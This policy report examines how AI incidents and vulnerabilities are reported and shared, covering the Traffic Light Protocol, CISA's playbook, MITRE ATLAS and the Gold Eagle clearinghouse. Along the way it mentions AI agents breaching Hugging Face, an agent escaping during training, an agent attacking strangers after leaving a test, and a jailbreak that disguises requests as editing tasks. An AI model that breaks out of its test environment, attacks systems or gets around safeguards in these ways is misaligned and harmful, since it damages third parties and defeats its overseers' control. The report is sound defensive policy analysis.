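Once a report leaves the custodian, the recipient needs to know who else may see it. People in cybersecurity often show this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels. According to SecurityWeek, a British government body created it in 1999. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published its own first version in 2016 and the current one in August 2022.

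The table below gives the definitions from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, which has four labels plus a stricter form of AMBER. The last column applies them to a developer that receives a report about a weakness in AI models.

| Label | Who may see the information | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it | Nothing that involves telling a colleague |
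| AMBER+STRICT | People in the organisation who need to know | Have its engineers test its models |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | Warn those clients as well |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | Discuss it with other developers |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

A recipient who wants to share more widely must get explicit permission from the source. The source can also add restrictions of its own.

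The labels are quick to use but offer little protection by themselves. The protocol is not a formal classification system and does not override freedom-of-information laws. It also contains no rules on encryption, so a file labelled RED may be unencrypted and readable by a hacker who obtains it.

Two of the definitions would also need adjusting for AI. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. A hospital that buys a triage model may not count as a client, so an AMBER label might not allow the developer to warn it. If nobody has defined the "community" for a GREEN report, recipients should assume it means people in cybersecurity and defence. A report about biological misuse could then reach thousands of network engineers without reaching biologists.

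Overly strict labels also stop people from learning. If a developer's head of safety hears in a RED briefing about a weakness, she can't ask her team to check for it. Cautious sources may use RED too often, since they would be blamed for a leak, while withholding information mostly harms other companies.

### One report in three versions

Here is an invented report from a developer, Company C, to a custodian:

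> On 12 May a tester found that our Model 4 would explain a restricted laboratory procedure if she disguised the request as an editing task. This worked in 31 of 50 attempts. Our filter checks only what users type, and it missed all 31. We have added a filter that checks the model's answers, and the method now works in 2 of 50 attempts. The same method also works on Company D's model, whose weights anyone can download. We have given the prompts and answers only to a cleared government team.

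The custodian can see from this that the problem is serious and affects more than one company. It can't judge how dangerous the answers were, so it has to rely on the cleared team. It also can't check whether Company C counted its successes fairly.

Other developers might receive this version, marked AMBER+STRICT:

> Safeguards against biological misuse can fail when a user disguises a request as an editing task. One developer saw this in more than half of its tests, and another company's model has the same weakness. Filters that check the answer stopped most cases, but filters that check only the request may miss it. Your safety team can ask us for a set of test prompts on a harmless subject.

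This gives developers something to test and a likely fix. They can use the harmless prompts to look for the weakness without handling dangerous biology. But a model's safeguards may be stronger or weaker for biology than for other subjects, so a good result on the harmless prompts would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

The public version might read:

> A developer has reported a weakness in safeguards against biological misuse that may affect several AI models. We have told developers how to test for it and reduce it. We will publish a fuller account by 1 December.

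A journalist could use this to ask each developer whether it had run the test. But a company choosing between AI suppliers wouldn't learn which were affected, and an independent researcher with a better idea for a filter wouldn't know what to work on.

Giving a date for the full account puts pressure on developers, who know that customers will ask questions when it appears. Company D's model complicates this, because people will still have unprotected copies in December. The custodian could publish the finding about filters on time and withhold the disguise, perhaps permanently.

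A delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives an invented example in which a developer finds that its new model is much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this privately, and agencies use the model to find and repair the weak points. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. Everything goes right in this example, but if the agencies had filed the report and done nothing, the secrecy would mainly have kept the infrastructure's owners from protecting themselves.

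### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No standing body existed to handle discoveries of this kind.

The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. In the OECD's terms, the weaknesses look like a hazard rather than an incident.

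These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users will need to replace the affected algorithms. NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are already available as replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Secrecy did unusually little harm because a replacement existed. A bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how the attack works, but a developer whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak as another model can hardly fix it without knowing roughly what the jailbreak is. A bank with hundreds of systems to convert would still want to know which algorithm to replace first.

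Outsiders also cannot check the December findings, because they have no access to them. By contrast, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify, because anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys.

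Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how promptly the companies reported. A standing custodian could have recorded when each report arrived and published the dates later. Alternatively, the companies could have published a cryptographic commitment to their findings, which would eventually let them prove what they had known and by when.

The government's public messages were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, a separate NSA notice described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements could be true, since a serious threat may take time to arrive, but readers without the details could not know whether they were. *The world is not ending*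 (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week, before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

A standing body could have prepared a single public summary in advance. But it might also have added to the confusion, unless the NSA had agreed to let it speak for everyone.

Anthropic and OpenAI could manage without such a body partly because they already deal with senior officials. A graduate student who found the same weaknesses might not know whom to call, and the first official she reached might not understand her. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that a central office would give people like her an obvious place to report, and companies could still use their own contacts. It estimates that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

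Even if a statement names no algorithm, anyone with a capable model can learn from it that widely used cryptography is worth searching for weaknesses. The companies reply that others would have searched anyway. They note that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, withholding the methods only delays others from finding the same weaknesses, and the benefit depends on how many organisations replace their cryptography before then.

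## CISA's playbook and MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative

For about two years, companies have had two places to report attacks on their own AI systems, though Anthropic and OpenAI had no standing body to take their cryptography findings to. The nonprofit MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. The cybersecurity agency CISA followed in January 2025 with the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to sharing information about such attacks with the government. Both channels are voluntary and offer some confidentiality. Neither organisation appears to have published how many AI incidents it has heard about, so it is hard to tell whether either channel works.

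### Where the playbook came from

The playbook belongs to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA has worked since 2021 with companies, other agencies and foreign governments to prepare for and respond to cyberattacks. In 2024 the JCDC held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would handle an imaginary attack. Microsoft hosted one, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the other. About 150 AI specialists from government, industry and abroad took part, by CISA's count. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure firms that were adopting AI.

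Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the playbook's partners, so some of the companies with the most to report had a chance to comment on the process. A company may also find it easier to call an agency whose staff it has already met. But an exercise mostly tests whether people know whom to call, and in a real incident the company's lawyers might tell them not to report it.

Joining the JCDC is voluntary, and CISA promises that membership doesn't affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts. This should reassure companies that would rather stay out, but it also means CISA can't use contracts to encourage reporting the way the White House tried to in 2024.

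### How a report moves through CISA

Suppose a bank in the JCDC discovers that someone has been manipulating its AI customer service agent. Before reporting this to CISA, the bank works through a checklist on how the information should be handled. It chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label to show how widely CISA may share the information, and it can ask CISA not to name it as the source. Other companies would then learn about the attack but not who reported it. CISA would still know, so the report would be confidential but not anonymous.

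CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) has a longer checklist for incidents, with nearly 60 items in nine groups. They include how the company detected the attack, which model the attacker targeted, how many users were affected and how the company responded. None of the items is compulsory, and CISA says it welcomes incomplete reports. CISA asks for much more detail than the OECD's format but requires less. That seems right for an attack in progress, when the company may know only that something odd is happening. The checklist also covers failed attacks and unconfirmed suspicions, which makes the JCDC one of the few bodies that openly invite reports of near misses, at least in security.

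The bank can email its report to the JCDC, or submit it through CISA's encrypted web form and then tell its JCDC contact that it has done so. Companies outside the JCDC can email their reports too.

The choice of channel matters because companies that follow the checklist report the attacker's prompt and the model's response, which could help someone repeat the attack. CISA wants companies to send little-known proofs of concept (demonstrations that an attack works) through a separate page for reporting vulnerabilities. A new prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is arguably also a proof of concept. CISA could make that clearer, because otherwise a busy security team will probably paste the prompt into an email.

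CISA then checks how reliable the report is, combines it with other information and removes anything that would identify the victims. It also adds context, such as a link to a similar attack on another company. Depending on the label, CISA may share the result with other companies, federal and state agencies or foreign partners. It may also warn other victims, act against the attacker's infrastructure or publish advice. CISA asks partners to share early and often because the cause of an AI security problem can be hard to identify, and two companies may each have part of the explanation.

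### A weakness in a maths app

The playbook uses the example of MathGPT, a small web app that answered maths questions with the help of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Someone found that certain typed requests could make the app run code that its developers had not intended it to run. This exposed the key that gave the app its paid access to GPT-3, which an attacker could have used to use up the developers' budget. Such requests could also knock the app offline. The person who found the problem told the developers, who replaced the key and began filtering some requests.

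The playbook works well for events of this sort. The table compares this one with a harder case, in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

| Part of the checklist | MathGPT | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed weakness in a public app | A confirmed break-in, with no human attacker |
| Affected AI systems | The app and GPT-3 | Hugging Face's systems, though the attacking model matters more |
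| Broader impacts | Possible charges and loss of service | What the agents reached, and whether they went further |
| Attacker | The person who found the weakness | AI agents in OpenAI's own security evaluation |
| Technical data | The requests and the app's responses | The agents' commands, but not why they attacked |

The checklist has 11 items about the attacker, more than in any other group. They concern the attacker's identity, tools and any attempts to cover tracks. OpenAI could have completed most of them accurately without explaining what it had told the agents to do or whether their training had encouraged the break-in. Another developer would need to know both to judge whether its own agents might do the same.

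CISA could share the MathGPT incident without naming the app, and other developers would still know what to check, because the lesson applies to any app that runs code written by a language model. It would be much harder to hide the source of an incident at a frontier developer.

### Attacks on AI, but not harm from AI

CISA explicitly excludes AI safety from the playbook, which it defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It also excludes fairness and ethics. CISA says companies should handle safety risks under their own procedures, so the playbook changes little in this area. A hospital could report that someone had tampered with its triage system, but the playbook offers no guidance on reporting that the system had failed without tampering. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would also fall outside the playbook.

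This limit is defensible. CISA's expertise is in cyberattacks, and the 2015 sharing law does not cover reports of most safety failures, so inviting companies to submit them might have exposed those companies to legal risk. NIST has kept a similar division. Raunak and Cihon said in May 2026 that NIST would start with two workstreams, one on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction.

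CISA now also accepts reports of control incidents under the October guidance, which fills part of the gap.

CISA called the playbook a living document and promised regular updates. A commentary in CyberScoop praised its checklist as comprehensive but called for additions in future versions. CISA does not appear to have published a second edition, even though AI agents have become far more capable since January 2025.

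### A smaller CISA

The JCDC lost most of its support staff in July 2025, six months after the playbook came out, when CISA's contract with the technology firm ICF expired. The number of ICF contractors at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. Those ten could stay only until the end of September unless the government approved an extension. The JCDC has only a small federal staff, and contractors did much of its daily work, such as writing memos and arranging meetings. A reporting system depends on such work, because someone has to read each report, call the company that sent it and agree with it on what other companies may be told.

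CISA as a whole also shrank. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had never replaced its chief AI officer. CISA also did not get initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, although other agencies did. The playbook was supposed to make clear with whom companies should share information about threats, but a single anonymous industry source told Axios that the cuts had made this harder to know.

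CISA shows some signs of recovery. In *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026), Geller reported that the acting director told staff the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, and that its new plan through 2030 promises closer partnerships with industry. But CISA was missing when the White House announced its Super Intelligence Force in early October, Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). A company might reasonably conclude that it was now more important to report to the White House than to CISA.

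The JCDC itself seems likely to survive, though as a smaller and perhaps slower operation. A budget request covered by Cybersecurity Dive sought to save roughly $29 million on the JCDC and a related programme through more efficient contracts.

It is unclear whether anyone uses the playbook. CISA does not appear to have released a count of AI incidents that companies have shared through the JCDC, or an example of a warning that came from one. The best-documented use is of the playbook's terminology. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a presentation on NIST's incident response guidance, applies a working definition that NIST shares with the playbook. A common definition is useful, but it doesn't show that any company has filled in the playbook's checklist.

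### A report in exchange for membership

MITRE's initiative grew out of Secure AI, a project that its Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in June 2024. The centre is a privately funded research body, so the initiative is outside government. MITRE (2024) named 16 collaborators, including Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase, Verizon Business, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and FS-ISAC, the information-sharing body for financial firms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not on the list. Because so many banks and security companies are involved, MITRE is probably better placed to learn about attacks on AI products in use than about accidents that happen while developers train their models.

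Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. The form has few required fields because MITRE wanted to make sharing easy, as its AI security lead, Christina Liaghati, explained in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024). According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), the most useful details to share are about the AI system, the people affected, the attacker and how the organisation detected the incident. MITRE based its format on STIX, a standard way of describing cyber threats that security software can read, so a bank could load a report into its own tools without retyping it.

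An organisation that reports an incident signs a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE keeps the report in a protected database, according to a presentation by Liaghati and Baker (2024). MITRE can then anonymise the report and share it with a community of trusted contributors, but not with outsiders. Organisations are considered for membership of that community after they submit an incident, though MITRE's announcement gave no admission criteria.

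This resembles the reward that Croxton and colleagues had proposed for their government hub four months earlier. Such an exchange can be unfair to organisations with no incidents to share. MITRE partly addresses this by also accepting successful red-teaming exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. A hospital that had never suffered an incident could test its own AI system and submit what it found, though a small hospital may not be able to afford the test. MITRE also doesn't promise membership in return for a submission, which lets it turn away companies that send in something trivial.

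Liaghati told IT Brew that anonymisation lets organisations share incidents without worrying about their reputations. It should reduce that worry, but a private agreement with MITRE can't protect organisations from courts or regulators.

MITRE compares the initiative with two other schemes it runs, its vulnerability list and the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing database (ASIAS). The vulnerability list is a poor comparison because everything on it is already public. ASIAS is closer because it pools safety information from across aviation to find hazards. Running ASIAS gives MITRE relevant experience, but companies still have to decide whether to trust MITRE with a different kind of confidential information.

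MITRE's scope is wider than CISA's on paper. Its launch statement covers "attacks or accidents" involving AI systems, and *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes plans to share information about "attacks and failures". But a format built around cyber threats suits attacks better. If a hospital's triage model began to overlook stroke patients after a routine update, there would be no attacker to describe, and the staff who noticed would probably not think to report it on a cybersecurity website.

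### ATLAS, the public catalogue

The initiative is part of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how the attacker does it). It also lists defences and describes real attacks and realistic tests as case studies. In February 2026 it contained 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 32 defences and 42 case studies, according to the online guide *MITRE ATLAS* (2026).

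Liaghati and Baker summarise one case study in which two people in China used fake videos of faces to get past a facial recognition system. They sent false invoices through the local government's tax system and stole $77 million. ATLAS breaks such a crime into steps, so a bank that also checks customers' faces can see where it might have caught the thieves.

ATLAS gives both reporting channels a common vocabulary. In its checklist, CISA asks companies to cite ATLAS techniques where possible. If a bank reported an attack to CISA and an insurer reported a similar one to MITRE, an analyst who saw both reports could match them even if the companies described events differently. But that would require CISA and MITRE to exchange reports, and it is unclear whether they do.

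The ShadowRay case shows what earlier sharing might achieve. Ray is software that companies use to run AI workloads, and one part of it did not check whether users had permission to start jobs. People disagreed over whether this was a vulnerability or a feature, so security scans left it out. According to Colter and colleagues, attackers exploited it for seven months, stealing sensitive information and using the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. By one estimate, the hijacked machines and computing time cost almost $1 billion.

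If a few victims had reported unexplained bills in the first month, a custodian might have noticed that they all used Ray and warned the rest while the argument continued. But the victims would have had to suspect an attack rather than blame a colleague for leaving a program running. Even without such reports, the work of security researchers turned the incident into a public case study. To add much to ATLAS, a confidential channel would have to find such cases sooner or find different ones.

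In principle, a confidential report could also lead to a public entry in ATLAS, because MITRE could describe a new technique without revealing which company had encountered it. MITRE says it is building on its experience with protected and anonymised reporting, while the ATLAS website documents incidents that are already public. There seems to be no known case of a confidential submission becoming an ATLAS entry, although outsiders couldn't recognise one that MITRE had anonymised well.

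### Little sign of incident reports

In late 2024 MITRE was still looking for organisations to test the submission system and say what information they wanted back. Liaghati and Baker showed a dashboard of trends labelled "notional", so it illustrated what MITRE hoped to offer rather than data from real reports. Sundar's plan for 2025 made faster incident sharing one of the project's four aims.

The latest account of the project, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), is less encouraging. Cunningham and Dotter do not mention the AI Incident Sharing initiative by name or say how many incidents anyone has submitted to it. They describe more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies and a switch to monthly updates. MITRE also produced its first Rapid Response Report, a quicker analysis of an emerging security incident. The new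 submission process they describe is for proposing additions to ATLAS, which is public. MITRE may still be collecting confidential reports, but the work it publicised was mostly on ATLAS.

Companies have remained interested in ATLAS. Ten of the 16 original collaborators also contributed to the phase of work that ended in April 2026, and six new organisations joined them, including Siemens and Lloyds Banking Group. Liaghati and Baker counted more than 150 organisations engaged with ATLAS in 2024. A company can use the catalogue every day without reporting anything, so that figure doesn't measure incident sharing.

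Public sources do not show whether the incident-sharing site still accepts reports in late 2026. The wider project was due to continue as Secure AI 2026, and MITRE does not seem to have announced that the initiative has closed. Access to the database is the main reward for submitting an incident, but a company deciding whether to submit one would currently have to ask MITRE how many reports the database holds.

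At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared how people document AI incidents with practice in aviation and cybersecurity. She wrote in her abstract, in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), that AI records rely on second-hand accounts and lack information about the systems involved. She recommended, among other things, a federal database with mandatory disclosure and the development of confidential submission systems. MITRE had launched such a system more than a year and a half earlier, and if it were well used, her recommendation would presumably have been less necessary. But her abstract doesn't discuss MITRE's initiative, so this is only weak evidence that the initiative has failed.

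CISA and MITRE could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing how many AI reports they receive each year and how many warnings result. NASA publishes the number of reports its aviation system receives without identifying any pilots. Very low numbers would be embarrassing, but they would help Congress decide whether to build another similar voluntary channel.

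## The Gold Eagle clearinghouse and the proposed AI-ISAC

CISA's playbook and MITRE's initiative deal mainly with attacks on AI systems. Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the Trump administration opened in July 2026, instead handles software vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could use) that people discover with the help of AI. It doesn't collect reports of AI systems that misbehave, but it does test whether companies will volunteer sensitive information to a new government programme before they know how it will protect them. Any AI incident reporting system would face the same question.

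### What the June order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities to avoid duplicate scans, and confirm that the vulnerabilities found were real. It would then help decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

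Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. The agencies would have to write terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Warner's bill would make a similar arrangement compulsory, but the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

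Early access differs from incident reporting, though the two could overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participating developers may face probing questions about their training data and the results of their own attempts to break their models. A candid answer might describe the same flaw as a confidential incident report, but the government would get that answer only if it asked the right question about a model that met the threshold.

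It is also unclear whether the threshold would cover models that a developer never plans to release. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects comments from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, O'Brien argues that the NSA should include models not planned for release, because companies use their most capable systems internally first, often long before releasing them. The September escape at OpenAI supports this point, since it happened during a training run.

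In June the administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A developer might reasonably fear that showing officials a dangerous capability during early access would lead to a similar order.

### From a report to a patch

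The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the Department of War. In its announcement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities, but it named no participating companies and gave no figures.

CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* gives an example of the problem the clearinghouse is meant to solve. In 2021, hackers exploited a weakness in Log4j, a free logging tool. Many commercial products rely on free software like this, but few companies record which free software they use, so CISA and others spent months finding and fixing the affected products. AI models can now find weaknesses much faster than people could in 2021, so more of these searches will be needed.

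Suppose a bank uses an AI model to scan its own systems and finds a bug in a piece of free software that thousands of other companies use. Going by CISA's description in August, which Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, summarises, and by what officials said at the launch, the report would move roughly like this:

1. The bank sends its report to Gold Eagle.
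2. Gold Eagle checks that the bug is real and that nobody has already reported it.
3. If the report meets CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an older web platform where the people who find bugs can work with the people who maintain the software.
4. Engineers from government and industry help to judge how urgent the bug is and to fix it.
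5. The clearinghouse distributes the patch, and the details become public.

Accounts from July differ on the order of these steps. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, for example, describes reports entering VINCE first, then going to Gold Eagle for triage. CISA's version is probably more reliable because it came later and CISA is one of the agencies in charge.

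The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE. The center has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since 1988 and has used VINCE since 2020, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the fullest of several law firm analyses. The newest part of the process is therefore the automated screening at the start. A new custodian for AI incidents would have no comparable track record.

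VINCE accepts some anonymous reports. Anonymity suits software bugs because an engineer can test a bug without knowing who found it. It would suit many AI incidents less well, since the custodian would often need to ask the reporter for logs or the agent's instructions.

### Bugs found with AI, not failures of AI

Gold Eagle is narrower than some descriptions suggest. The order mentions only software vulnerabilities, but the Congressional Research Service describes the clearinghouse as a place to centralise information about "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", which could include almost any AI failure related to security. The table shows where a few different events would probably go.

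| Event | Would it go to Gold Eagle? | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model finds a bug in hospital software | Yes | VINCE, or the software's maker |
| A person finds the same bug without AI | Probably not | VINCE |
| Criminals are already using the bug to break into hospitals | No | Existing channels for cyber incidents |
| A new prompt gets past a chatbot's safeguards | Doubtful | The developer, or CISA's page for vulnerabilities |
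| An agent leaves a test and attacks strangers | No | The October process for control incidents |
| A model unfairly rejects loan applications | No | The lender, or its regulator |

The second and third rows follow CISA's guidance as explained in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. CISA says people should keep using VINCE for traditional vulnerability disclosure and companies should report active incidents through their existing channels.

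A single event can also fall only partly within Gold Eagle's remit. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, any software bug they used to get in was a vulnerability that AI had discovered, so Gold Eagle could in principle have helped to fix it everywhere else. It would have had no use for an account of why the agents attacked. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are closer to its remit because AI found those too, but Gold Eagle exists to get bugs patched, and weaknesses in the mathematics can't be patched.

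The people who report to Gold Eagle will often have different motives from those who report AI incidents. A researcher who finds a bug in someone else's program may get credit for the discovery, while a developer whose agent escaped is reporting its own failure. So thousands of reports to Gold Eagle would be weak evidence that developers would volunteer their own incidents. The bank in the example is a better comparison, because its report could reveal that its own systems had been exposed for years.

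### The questions that lawyers raised

Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates pointed out that the administration had not explained how companies could join, how it would decide what to fix first, or what confidentiality protections applied. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) added practical questions about how long findings would stay within the group of participants, whether a software company could warn its customers about a bug in the meantime, and whether participants would have to commit to writing or installing patches.

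The most important question for safety is whether members may warn their customers about a bug before a patch is ready. If a supplier of hospital software learned of a serious bug through Gold Eagle and had to wait for a patch before telling hospitals, they would have no chance to disconnect the affected system. But if the supplier told every hospital earlier, news of the bug would soon reach someone who wanted to exploit it. Both rules are defensible, but a company would want to know which one applied before it joined.

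Banks also worried that sending vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose them to regulators or lawsuits, as a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). Treasury is an awkward choice to manage Gold Eagle because it also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Federal Aviation Administration had NASA run its reporting system to avoid this kind of overlap.

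Carnegie Mellon's institute is a more reassuring custodian because it is a federally funded research and development centre, which must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. K&L Gates thinks the government chose this structure so that companies would trust the institute with sensitive data. But such centres must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsoring agency, here the Department of War. It is unclear how this would affect a company that expected the institute to keep information from the government.

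The 2015 sharing law was supposed to provide most of the legal protection. At the launch, a senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law, which now expires on 11 December. Even while the law is in force, it protects companies only if they share information in the way it requires. K&L Gates warns that sending a report through a university's platform, as the White House asked, might not count as sharing it with the federal government, so a company that did this could still be unprotected.

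K&L Gates suggests that companies also consider the older Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program. Once the government validates a submission about critical infrastructure, the program can protect it from public-records requests and from use by regulators. This might help a power company, but probably not a small firm that makes accounting software.

Individual researchers have less legal protection. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline hacking charges over good-faith security research. Any administration could change this policy, and it does not stop states from prosecuting or companies from suing. Section 4 of the June order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The two instructions are compatible as long as everyone agrees on what counts as good faith. But a researcher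 whose AI agent went further than she intended, as AISI's did, would want stronger protection than a policy in a prosecutors' manual.

CISA's August guidance settled some questions about how reports would move through the system, but apparently not these legal ones. In September, Wiley Rein's lawyers were still advising companies to check whether the 2015 sharing law covered them and, if in doubt, to look for protection in whatever contract governed their participation. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* describes the system as not yet available to the public and leaves open whether it will be. The order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so if an official leaked a company's report, the company would have to rely on a statute or a contract.

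This uncertainty could affect what companies report as well as whether they report. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, says companies may hesitate most to report vulnerabilities that have no fix yet. Early coordination would be most useful for those vulnerabilities. Steptoe advises companies to decide in advance who may report to Gold Eagle and when to involve lawyers. This is sensible but will presumably slow a system whose main selling point is speed.

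### Can it handle the volume?

Security experts were divided over whether Gold Eagle was needed. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI security firm Corridor, argued that the private sector was already doing a great job and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, saw value in checking reports before they reached software maintainers, removing duplicates, and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had enough analysts. Without more money, reports might wait weeks or months.

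Funding is uncertain too. The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and the order relies on funds that agencies already have.

Anthropic's separate programme for finding vulnerabilities, Project Glasswing, gives some idea of the scale. Security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November. Only 217, or about 0.6%, were marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have fixed bugs without updating the record, but the gap is still large. Even at one hour per finding, checking the whole list would take about 20 specialists a year.

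Duplicates made up only 4.4% of those findings, but the findings all came from one company. A clearinghouse taking reports from hundreds of companies with similar models would probably receive many more duplicates. Better screening would then save maintainers time, but somebody would still have to write the patches. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that fears about false reports were already somewhat out of date because organisations had got better at filtering them out with AI. He thought the government could help more by telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it.

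An AI incident hub might have a similar problem, because automated monitors could produce reports much faster than developers could change how their models behave. A custodian that measured its success by the number of reports would miss this.

A database of unpatched vulnerabilities is also an obvious target for hackers. Moussouris asked why anyone would attack more than a thousand separate software projects if they could find all the bugs in one place. The White House said at the launch that it was still building a way to share information about vulnerabilities without leaking it.

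The agencies do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Without a public count of reports, duplicates or patches, outsiders cannot tell whether Gold Eagle has made software safer. Moussouris had urged Treasury in August to record a baseline so that people could judge the programme later. One possible baseline is the delay between hackers first exploiting a weakness and a patch arriving, which the security company Mandiant found in March to average seven days. If Gold Eagle works, that delay should shrink for the software it covers.

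The programme has also lost one of its main backers. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who presented Gold Eagle to the press, left in November (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). The intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, is due to run Cairncross's former office temporarily while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Treasury manages the clearinghouse, so it may carry on much as before. But spies can use unpatched bugs, so some companies may be uneasy about reporting them to a programme that consults an office under the head of intelligence.

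### An ISAC for AI

The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC. The order that created Gold Eagle does not establish or mention an AI-ISAC. One could still exist, since companies can form an ISAC without an executive order.

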